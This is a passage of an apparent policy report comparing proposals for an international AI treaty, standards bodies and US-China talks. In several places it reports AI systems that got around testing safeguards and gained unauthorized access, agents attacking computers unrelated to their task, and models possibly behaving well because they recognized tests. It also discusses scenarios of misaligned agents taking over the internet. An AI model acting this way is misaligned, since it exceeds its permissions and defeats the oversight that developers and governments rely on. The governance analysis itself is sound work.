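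This evidence is thin, because governments can all endorse the word "safe" and still disagree about which models a ban would stop. The proposed red lines would also be difficult to apply. Nobody can yet show reliably that a model is not misaligned, so a ban on AI that may be misaligned might cover every advanced model or none. A ban on AI that plans over long periods might cover agents that companies already sell.

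A duty is easier to enforce when a breach is easy to recognize, as it is when a waste shipment arrives without written consent. Some AI duties could work the same way. The following are illustrations on the Basel pattern and do not come from the chapter:

- A government that learns of a serious AI incident on its territory notifies all parties within 72 hours.
- A government notifies the secretariat before any developer under its jurisdiction starts a training run above a set amount of computing power.
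- No party gives an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

Once other states find out about an incident, they can check the dates to see whether a deadline was missed. The threshold for training runs would need regular updates, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. The nuclear duty is the simplest to word and probably the hardest to check. Separate protocols could cover liability for damage and the sharing of profits, as one did for liability under the Basel Convention.

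Villalobos and Maas also want a new or existing international institution to be able to verify compliance from the start, whereas most framework conventions leave verification to protocols. If states would not accept a detailed verification system, the parent treaty could set up a basic one, which the Conference of the Parties could develop without a protocol. This would avoid another round of ratifications, though a government that resists inspections in a treaty will probably resist them in the Conference too.

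They would also have the parent treaty list the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. States could add subjects as new problems appeared. A list would stop governments from spending years deciding what to discuss first, but it could not make them agree. For more than half a century, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has obliged its parties to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament, and the nuclear powers still have their arsenals.

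The remaining choice is to reward compliance economically, which Villalobos and Maas say research has shown makes treaties more effective. Parties could open their markets only to those that meet international risk management standards. They could also make some benefits of AI conditional on keeping the treaty's duties, much as countries that renounce nuclear weapons can get help with civilian nuclear power. A market rule could also affect companies from countries outside the treaty, since they would have to meet the standard to sell in the parties' markets.

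This may be the most practical of their ideas, but its effect depends on who joins. If the leading AI powers stayed out, a group with large markets could still put pressure on foreign developers, but it would have few AI benefits to offer or withhold. Conditions on benefits could also deter the developing countries that the wide scope is meant to attract, if those countries had expected to share the technology without conditions.

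### The expert panel on AGI

Villalobos soon helped bring the idea to the UN. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, founded in 1992, consists of all the Assembly's former presidents. The dw2 blog post *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025) likens it to the British House of Lords. The Council convened a panel of experts on AGI, which released its report in May 2025. The panel's chair was Jerome Glenn, who heads The Millennium Project, an organization that studies the future. According to the organization's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), the members included Villalobos, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Lan Xue of China, Jaan Tallinn of Estonia, Renan Araujo of Brazil, Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea and Mariana Todorova of Bulgaria.

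The panel warned that AGI, which it defined to include AI that surpasses people, could emerge within the decade. It expected great benefits for science, health and development. Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a briefing for the former presidents, listed the six dangers in the report:

- a loss of human oversight that nobody could reverse;
- weapons of mass destruction in the hands of states or others;
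- attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids;
- concentration of power, inequality and instability;
- threats to humanity's existence, from misuse or from AI that acts on its own goals;
- the loss of the benefits that well-managed AGI could bring.

The case for acting early depends mostly on the first and fifth of these dangers. If people could not regain control afterwards, governments would have to act beforehand. The panel found that leading developers had no viable way to prevent the gravest risks with high confidence. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* compares the situation to the Cold War, when shared fear of an uncontrolled nuclear arms race led to agreements. The comparison gives some hope, but governments would have to regulate AGI on the basis of forecasts, whereas the nuclear powers had seen what the weapons did to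 two cities before they negotiated any limits.

The panel asked the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider four measures. A global observatory would track research and development and give member states early warnings. An international certification system would identify good practice and certify AGI as secure and trustworthy. A UN Framework Convention on AGI would set shared objectives and "flexible protocols" for managing the risks and distributing the benefits fairly. The UN would also study whether to create an AGI agency, whose work the panel expected to be far more complex than the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) work on nuclear energy.

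Mandatory certification could have the same effect as the fourth tier in the CIGI proposal, a ban that lasts until safety methods improve. Certifiers would have to verify that a system shares human values, stays under control and does not deceive. If developers have no reliable way to ensure this, as the panel believed, an honest certifier would have to refuse every application.

The convention, as Glenn summarizes it, is closer to the CIGI proposal than to a hybrid because its protocols would contain the rules, but its subject, AGI, is much narrower. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* reports that a letter to the Assembly's president early in 2025 had asked for a convention with separate sections on AGI and on narrow AI, which performs specific tasks. A convention on AGI alone would depend heavily on a disputed definition. Glenn noted in May 2026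 that some people thought AGI already existed by the definition of early AGI. States would need to settle the definition before they knew whether the treaty covered the systems now in use.

The former presidents hold no office in the Assembly, and the report is not binding. The panel submitted the report to the Assembly's sitting president and planned briefings for UN officials. A year later, Glenn still listed a special session among ideas for discussion. The UN's scientific panel does part of the observatory's work, but Glenn quoted Bengio, who co-chairs it, as saying it had no working group on AGI. One of its groups does study misalignment. Meanwhile, Villalobos was leading work on a draft UN treaty on AI and AGI at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology.

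### Singapore's call

Former officials had put forward the idea of a convention before Balakrishnan, a member of a sitting government, raised it in a speech in September 2026. He asked states only to explore a convention, although newspapers reported that Singapore had proposed one. He told reporters afterwards that it was too early to conclude that a convention was necessary, but that at least discussions had begun, according to CNA.

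Balakrishnan's three risks were loss of control, misuse and upheaval. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Foreign Minister warns it’s too late to pause AI development* reported his warning that "rogue actors" could misuse AI to create biological weapons or other weapons of mass destruction or disruption. This category is narrower than the CIGI proposal's concept of weaponization because it leaves out governments' own use of AI, which may make his proposal easier for military powers to accept. He did touch on state use in a thought experiment, when he asked whether people would want a human or an AI to control the nuclear button.

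He refused to call for a halt to AI development, arguing that it was too late because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the huge financial incentives for companies that already have frontier models. He did not argue that a halt would be unnecessary or harmful. He compared AI to a fast car, which needs good brakes as well as a powerful engine, and shared traffic rules once it leaves its own neighbourhood. The same rivalry is also an obstacle to the binding safeguards he prefers. Governments may accept a testing rule more readily than a halt because it restricts them less, but only as long as the tests rarely stop a model they want.

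The safeguards he described were rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways for people to intervene when a system behaves unexpectedly. As a start, he suggested scientific cooperation that could go ahead while governments disagree about rules. Countries could work towards a shared understanding of what AI can do, develop comparable testing methods, and set up ways to report serious incidents quickly across borders.

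Comparable tests would help governments use each other's results. Suppose a laboratory in one country has non-experts question a model for a day and finds that it cannot help with a biological weapon, while a laboratory elsewhere has specialists work with it for a month and finds that it can. Neither government can rely on the other's result, and a company could quote whichever it preferred. With a common method, states could at least see whether they disagree about the model or about how much risk to tolerate. Incident reports would also help, since a weakness found in one country may be present in the same model elsewhere. Governments could adopt common tests and share incident reports without a treaty.

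For the longer term, Balakrishnan mentioned a possible new institution that could set technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does, and verify compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. He also insisted that all states have a meaningful stake, not just those with "the most advanced models, the deepest pockets", The Straits Times reported.

Singapore is a small state that depends on trade, and Balakrishnan told the Assembly that shared rules restrain the arbitrary use of power. Regional and bilateral arrangements could complement universal rules but not replace them, he said, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026). Where wide agreement is not possible, he favoured flexible groups that admit more members over time and eventually become part of the global system, and he gave two Asia-Pacific trade pacts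 as examples. An AI group of this kind would resemble the core group in the CIGI proposal, except that trade partners gain from a pact even when others stay out.

The common legal framework that Erdoğan called for could be a framework convention, a set of separate treaties, or model laws for parliaments to copy. Turkey's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, also signed the declaration by Finland and Norway, so Turkey supports at least exploring a new institution.

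### The declaration led by Finland and Norway

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland. The text published by Finland's president refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems. The signatories want AI to remain under human "direction, oversight and control", and they want countries in all regions to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Such access is a concern for governments that could not test a frontier model themselves.

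In the declaration, the leaders ask UN members only to "explore" a new institution, which might, among other things, convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. They do not mention a convention, although an institution with verification powers would probably need a treaty. Some coverage overstated the declaration, including a Straits Times report that described it as a call for binding government oversight.

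Meetings triggered by capability thresholds could suit AI better than the fixed calendar of a Conference of the Parties, because AI can change a great deal between two annual meetings. But someone would have to choose the thresholds and notice when a model crossed one. The developer will usually know first, because it tests its models before anyone outside sees them. The system would therefore have to require developers to report test results, whereas the declaration asks for shared reporting only of serious incidents.

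Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also said he would personally prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN. But he left its form open so that governments with reservations about the UN would not reject the whole initiative, InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reported. He hoped to bring in the United States and China later and believed some safeguards would serve both countries' interests. Støre saw the G7 and the G20, which Britain is due to lead next, as more focused places to advance the talks. Like Singapore, the organizers chose not to ask for a pause or a slowdown.

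Britain, France, Italy and Poland did not sign, which left out much of Europe's AI capacity. The Hindustan Times reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the initiative. The day after the launch, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026).

Some critics who shared the leaders' concern wanted faster action. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He thought politicians were losing control of the companies rather than the technology. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported that he wanted the EU and the American government to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and their companies with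 fines in the billions. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for coordination but urged every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and immediately stop the most dangerous development.

National enforcement would be quicker than a treaty, and nothing in the declaration prevents it. It works best against companies with offices, staff or sales in the country that acts. Smaller states have little power over a developer that does no business with them, and those states have the most to gain from common rules.

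Some follow-up came within two months. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November Finland joined other governments, researchers and several of the largest AI companies in a pledge made in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. The pledge is similar to Singapore's first steps and, unlike a treaty between states, has companies among its supporters.

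### How the designs differ

| Design | Scope | First duties | Bodies | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIGI proposal | Benefits, global risks and decisions about AI | General commitments, then an early safety protocol | Conference of the Parties; five bodies under the safety protocol | All states; a core group first for safety |
| Villalobos and Maas | Most AI issues that need international rules | Red lines and verification in the parent treaty | Conference of the Parties; an existing or new body to verify | Open to all states |
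| AGI panel | AGI | Shared objectives, with rules in protocols | Observatory, certification system, possibly an agency | UN members |
| Singapore | Loss of control, misuse by rogue actors, upheaval in society | None yet; shared tests and incident reports as first steps | Existing UN bodies, perhaps a new institution | All states, with smaller groups where needed |
| Finland and Norway | Frontier models | None binding | A possible institution for standards and verification | 20 countries and the European Commission so far |

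The most demanding designs come from researchers, who do not have to win parliamentary votes or justify data centre closures to voters. The two initiatives by sitting governments contain no binding duties, which is probably one reason so many leaders could support the Nordic one within days. The texts of both initiatives leave open almost everything that Villalobos and Maas would settle in the parent treaty.

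The difference in scope could matter sooner than the difference in duties. A specialized AI tool that helps to design viruses is far from AGI, so a convention on AGI alone might not cover it. The safety protocol in the CIGI proposal would cover it, as would a convention built on Singapore's list of risks.

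## The case for a treaty that limits or bans the most capable AI

Some researchers and campaigners want a limit on the most capable AI in the first treaty, because they think it is the one rule that states cannot leave to a second round of talks. Singapore, Finland and Norway, however, chose not to ask for a halt to AI development, and the CIGI proposal leaves its ban on unacceptably risky systems to a protocol.

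### The argument from timing

A framework convention can take more than a decade to produce exact duties, as the climate convention did. The danger from AI could arrive sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, worried that within 6 to 12 months a large group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet by infecting computers everywhere. If he is even roughly right, a convention signed in 2027 with a safety protocol that followed in the 2030s would be little help.

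The argument depends on the danger being both near and severe, because only then is a slow start dangerous in itself. States would have time to negotiate protocols if a severe danger were decades away, and they could repair the damage from a near but modest one and write better rules afterwards.

However, a strict first treaty could also be slow, because governments would hesitate to close down their companies' best projects. Supporters of a limit can answer that the treaty could take effect once just two countries had ratified it, the United States and China, which have by far the most AI computing power.

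Supporters of a framework convention answer the objection about delay differently, by proposing that states sign the urgent protocol on the same day as the parent treaty. States did this in 1980 with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which they adopted together with three protocols. They also required each new party to accept at least two protocols, so no government could join the parent treaty alone. An AI convention with a compulsory safety protocol would meet most of the objection, but it would also lose much of the usual appeal of a framework convention.

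### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In March 2025 Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals of the previous two years and added their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Rebecca Scholefield and Otto Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, and Samuel Martin is independent. Their treaty would let companies go on building more capable models unless auditors found an unacceptable risk. It would work in four steps:

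1. A developer's model exceeds a set amount of computing power in training. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, choose this threshold and revise it.
2. The institutes or other public bodies test the model during development, at intervals that the institutes approve. They examine its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms can audit the developer's security, risk management and safety culture.
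3. The institutes judge whether the model poses an unacceptable risk through loss of control, some other malfunction or malicious use. They may ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below set levels.
4. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the states that joined the treaty must make sure that development pauses.

Scholefield and colleagues would ideally have the rules cover military as well as civilian models, and they consider the treaty effective only if the United States and China both join. They give no exemption to an international laboratory, whereas the CIGI proposal would let a joint lab build systems that are illegal elsewhere.

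Computing power is a convenient trigger because it tends to rise with a model's abilities and because outsiders can detect and measure it more easily than data or algorithms. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes set the threshold. The thresholds in the drafts they reviewed differ by a factor of ten thousand, from 10²¹ operations in a 2023 proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil to 10²⁵ in one by the campaign group PauseAI. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so the lowest threshold would cover models far weaker than today's chatbots. The EU's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ to identify general-purpose models that may pose a systemic risk.

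Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If, for illustration, developers needed only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same ability, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 3 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁵ the year after. A dangerous system that is nine times over the threshold today would be at the threshold in two years and just as dangerous. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties review the threshold at least once a year in Geneva, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest a review every couple of months. Treaty amendments take far longer, so it makes sense to let the institutes revise the threshold.

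The treaty is less clear about the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they require a pause when an institute finds that it does. Suppose an institute tests a model for a month and sees nothing alarming, but suspects that the model behaved well because it recognized the tests. The institute is neither convinced that the model is safe nor able to find that it is dangerous, so the treaty could be read either to stop development or to let it continue.

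This case could be common. The British institute says that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. If developers have to prove safety, as Miotti and Wasil want, the conditional treaty might stop nearly every model above the threshold. If auditors have to prove danger, they need evidence strong enough to justify closing a project worth billions. The researcher Luca Righetti has proposed designing tests to produce such evidence, for example a randomized trial of whether non-experts with access to a model could create a biological weapon. A good result would be persuasive to ministers, but such a trial takes time and covers only one danger.

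Tests of a model's inner workings may require security clearance, so each country's institute might audit only the models built there. The American and Chinese governments would then each have to trust the other country's institute to judge that country's models, even though each institute would have reasons to be lenient towards domestic companies.

### Proposals to ban superintelligence

A conditional treaty would let a company build a superintelligence if auditors approved it. Andrea Miotti, the founder and head of the campaign group ControlAI, argued against allowing this in a June 2026 essay for the online magazine Persuasion. He wants an international ban on all development of superintelligence.

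Miotti thinks that export controls and pre-release tests suit dangerous tools, which do harm through the people who use them, but that a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives and could overpower a country's security forces. He sees no technical solution in sight, because developers grow AI systems from data and do not know how those systems work. He would still see a case for a treaty if a scientist found a way to control a superintelligence, because without government action nothing would stop another company or country from building one without that method.

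Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then form a group of countries that do the same. Members would monitor chips and data centres for violations, and could respond to outsiders with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. He urges them to act soon because better algorithms and smaller chips may, within a few years, make superintelligence projects too small to detect.

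That trend is a good reason to start early, but it would also weaken a ban already in force. If a superintelligence eventually needs no more than a modest data centre, inspectors will miss it whether states signed the treaty in 2027 or 2035. A ban that relies on watching large facilities would give the parties time, which they would have to use to find something more durable.

Miotti compares the task to nuclear non-proliferation, which people also once thought impossible, and notes that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. The Non-Proliferation Treaty placed fewer demands on the strongest states, because it let five of them keep their weapons, whereas a ban on superintelligence would most restrict the countries closest to building it. But a ban would have one advantage over disarmament, because no country would have to give up a weapon it already relies on.

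A ban also needs a practical test, because nobody can measure the intelligence of a system that does not yet exist. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft agreement that uses computing power as the test. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes the plan, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, as centered on a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI. One condition they propose for ending the restrictions is an established consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work. Finke points out that such a ceiling slows progress without stopping it, since developers can still improve their data and algorithms. The ceiling would have to keep falling to have the same effect.

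In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill for a permanent national ban on AI that could exceed human cognitive abilities, Common Dreams reported. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safeguards. Companies that broke the ban could be forced to shut down, and individual developers could go to prison for 20 years.

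The usual objection is that few states would join, or that the ones that matter would stay out. Many countries have joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no country that has nuclear weapons is among them. Miotti can point to supporters as far apart as Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and to more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have called for binding limits. Almost none of these people can commit a government to a treaty. Balakrishnan's view that it is too late for a halt is a stronger objection to a cap on today's training runs than to a ban on systems nobody has built, though the companies' investors may be paying for those systems.

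### Purpose, duration and exit

States can sign a convention with vague aims even if they want different things from it. If they agree to a ban or a cap, they have to decide when it should end, which requires agreeing on its purpose. Lennart Finke, of ETH Zürich, explored these choices for an agreement in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power used to train an AI. He assumed that some weaker countries would stay outside and that no party could switch off another's data centres. Under those assumptions, governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

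Governments might sign the treaty for different reasons, among them fear of human extinction, a breakdown of military deterrence, engineered pandemics or mass unemployment. If researchers then found a reliable way to keep AI under control, a government that had signed out of fear of extinction would want to raise the cap, whereas one that had signed to protect jobs would want to keep it. Both could claim to be faithful to the treaty unless the parties had specified in the text which danger it was meant to address.

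Earlier agreements offer little guidance on when to end a treaty limiting AI. Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for ending the whole agreement once its purpose was achieved. Most only set terms for individual states to withdraw. A ban on biological weapons needs no end date because hardly anyone expects to want such weapons later, but many supporters of a limit on AI expect to want more capable AI once it is safe.

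The drafters could leave out an exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can always end a treaty if they all consent. A single state can generally leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties intended to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks a likely example is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. But the rule applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and competent negotiators would foresee this one.

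A fixed term is the easiest to check, since nobody can dispute the date, but it also lets companies prepare for the cap's expiry. They could stockpile chips, build data centres and begin a huge training run the day the cap expired, and they would know when to lobby against renewal.

The parties could instead ask a council of experts whether the risk has fallen far enough. If they asked it for the overall chance of catastrophe, some governments would reject the answer because they weigh the dangers differently. If they asked whether researchers had solved a list of specific technical problems, the answer would be clearer, but the list might omit the problem that mattered. Companies would also have a strong incentive to meet the wording of the list without serving its purpose.

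Finke recommends combining a fixed period for the cap with conditions for relaxing it afterwards, which a new organization founded at the start would specify. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. This nearly reverses the order of a framework convention, because the parties would agree on the exact limit first and leave the harder political questions for later. It carries the same risk of deadlock, so the treaty would have to specify whether the cap stays or lapses if the parties cannot agree.

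Finke suggests four months' notice for early withdrawal, which is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study. He bases the figure on how quickly an outsider could catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that saw an outsider building one could leave the treaty in time to stay ahead. But a party could also prepare in secret, give notice when ready, and start training four months later. A longer notice period would better protect the other parties against this but leave them more exposed to countries outside the treaty. States that expect to detect secret preparations can accept a short period.

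### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Amodei accepts much of the argument about timing but rejects a ban. He asks companies and governments to slow the growth of AI models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Two developments changed his mind in 2026. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing part of the work of building its successors. The other was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task.

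He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. But he writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could now greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. This is his main disagreement with Miotti. A short limit is enough if alignment research can succeed in a year or two, but if no solution is in sight, it only postpones the danger, and states would need a ban with no end date.

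The essay sets out three steps, which do not have to come strictly in order:

- Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, to check its training and safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
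- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the last of Amodei's three steps could lead to a treaty with China. He suggests starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a duty to test powerful models before release, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement could follow. He also mentions a full global pause but considers it unlikely.

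His model for the speed limit is SALT, the American-Soviet arms talks of the 1970s. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion column, objects that satellites could count the missiles SALT capped, but a data centre training a model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but a treaty would require China to admit them to its laboratories and the United States to do the same.

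Amodei also wants democracies to keep as large a lead over China as possible, partly by stopping sales of AI chips, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He argues that a wider lead over the next three to five years would make it easier to negotiate limits later, but he also fears a takeover of the internet within a year. A wider lead may also make agreement harder, since Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Even an equal cap on computing power could keep China in second place if American companies had better algorithms when the cap began.

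In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gave three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. As the head of a leading AI company, he has a commercial interest in a slowdown that keeps companies in their current order, and a greater one in avoiding a ban. His new proposals were for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A legislature can pass such a law without waiting for a treaty, but the law would not bind companies in China.

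## The case for standards bodies, bilateral agreements and voluntary commitments

A treaty may need approval from dozens of legislatures, whereas a domestic law like the one Amodei wants needs only one. Some writers favour instruments that apply across borders but need no ratification, because they think a treaty binding the United States and China is unachievable for now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that he opposed global regulation. Lee Jae-min, a law professor at Seoul National University, expects that even a successful negotiation could take years, and thinks emergency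 safeguards may be the minimum that rival governments can agree on in the meantime.

### A standards body like those in global finance

Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed a detailed plan of this kind in Foreign Affairs on 3 December. An international organization would write safety standards for AI, certify the countries that meet them and name those that do not. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries. Leaders could found the organization through a summit declaration, and Trager thinks it could be running within months.

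His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has since grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards. It has only 65 staff, based in Paris, according to CNAS (2022), an American think tank. The members agree on the standards by consensus. Experts from other governments then review how well each country applies them, including how its government regulates banks, but they do not inspect the banks themselves.

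An AI body could divide the work in the same way. Trager suggests that its standards might prohibit models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require companies to accept monitoring and outside safety evaluations. They might also allow AI to build its own successors only under strict supervision, with people able to stop the process. Members could revise the standards quickly, as FATF did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

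No treaty obliges a country to follow FATF's standards, but a country that ignores them can end up on its grey list or blacklist. Members must require their banks to scrutinise business with blacklisted countries more closely. A bank that fails to do this risks fines in the billions and the loss of the partner banks it needs to clear dollar payments, so many banks withdraw from those countries. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argued in Fortune (2026) that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control, because nuclear programmes belonged to states and had identifiable sites, while private companies develop advanced AI on commercial infrastructure that is already spread around the world.

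Companies have reason to want common standards, since one set of tests costs less than many. As Brookings' *Small yards, big tents* points out, the World Trade Organization treats differing national standards as possible barriers to trade and encourages countries to adopt international ones. Many governments also have few existing rules that common standards would need to replace. Andrew Bailey of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, warned that many jurisdictions lack effective procedures for the development and release of frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

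The proposed penalty is a loss of trade. In an earlier version of the plan, Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) suggested that states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting specialized hardware to those countries. A country might have to adopt both rules to get its own certificate. Each new member would then enlarge the market closed to outsiders. Trager's 2026 essay adds that members could withhold, for example, Dutch lithography machines, German optics, South Korean memory, and chipmaking materials from Japan and Taiwan.

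These penalties probably would not work on the two countries that matter most. FATF's lists hurt because banks need dollars, so much of their force comes from the United States. An AI body would have to restrain the United States itself, and FATF's record there is mixed. FATF has never put the country on either list, though in 2016 its reviewers gave it their lowest grade for its rules on revealing who really owns a company. Congress passed a law to fix these rules in January 2021, and its reporting requirement took effect in 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies from that requirement.

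Threatening to withhold the most advanced lithography machines from China would change little, because the Dutch government already refuses to let China have them. Members could offer access as a reward for good regulation, but Washington is tightening its controls on chips for China. Trager still thinks both powers would probably join, especially if their trading partners did.

LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, rely more on those partners. They want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to open their combined markets only to companies that accept independent audits and pre-deployment testing. This resembles the market rule Villalobos and Maas suggest but would not need a treaty. A company could respond by keeping its best model out of those markets.

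Trager argues that members could easily check whether a country had adopted the standards, because laws are public. They could find out whether American law requires companies to report incidents, for example, without sending inspectors. But a country can pass a good law and not enforce it. FATF had this problem with its own members, and since 2013 it has graded how well a country's system works separately from what its laws require. To check enforcement for AI, Trager would use data from the companies that supply computing power, along with agreements under which leading developers share information.

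The members would also have to decide who writes the standards. SCSP, an American think tank, has designed a similar forum in which states would have two thirds of the votes, and companies and other non-state members one third. States with more qualifying AI companies would get more votes. The United States might find such a body easy to join, but the companies' home governments would have most of the influence over the rules for those companies.

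### The hotline between Washington and Beijing

Two governments can make an agreement without recruiting other countries to join. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, which the press calls a hotline. They also established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The American text refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI.

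The hotline is meant for emergencies that one side might mistake for an attack. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company without anyone's orders, Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States. A quick and credible explanation could stop Beijing from retaliating. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that it is unclear how either government would currently reassure the other in such a case.

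The two governments have published very little about how the channel will work. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not give a starting date or explain which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to disclose. As of mid-November, public statements also left out who would staff it and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether a stolen model, a hacked ministry or a market crash set off by trading software would count as an incident. A government also can't report an incident that its companies have kept quiet about, so the channel would work better alongside a reporting duty like the one in Trager's standards.

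The agreement does not limit AI development. Trump said after the summit that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, however, he announced that the two would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start.

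The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described another understanding from Shenzhen, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Its scope is uncertain because he referred to both "any military decisions" and "major" military operations in the same interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Only the first phrase would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target.

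Bessent had also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, would make this the centre of the talks. They want technical experts to exchange methods for testing and reducing risks, without binding commitments or discussion of export controls. Leaving out export controls would protect the talks from trade disputes, but it conflicts with Trager's plan, in which access to chips is one of the main ways to put pressure on a country.

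Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes going beyond a hotline to a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. She thinks the pact could work without trust, but each side would need evidence that the other had braked, and a hotline provides only the other side's word.

### The White House accord and the Manchester Compact

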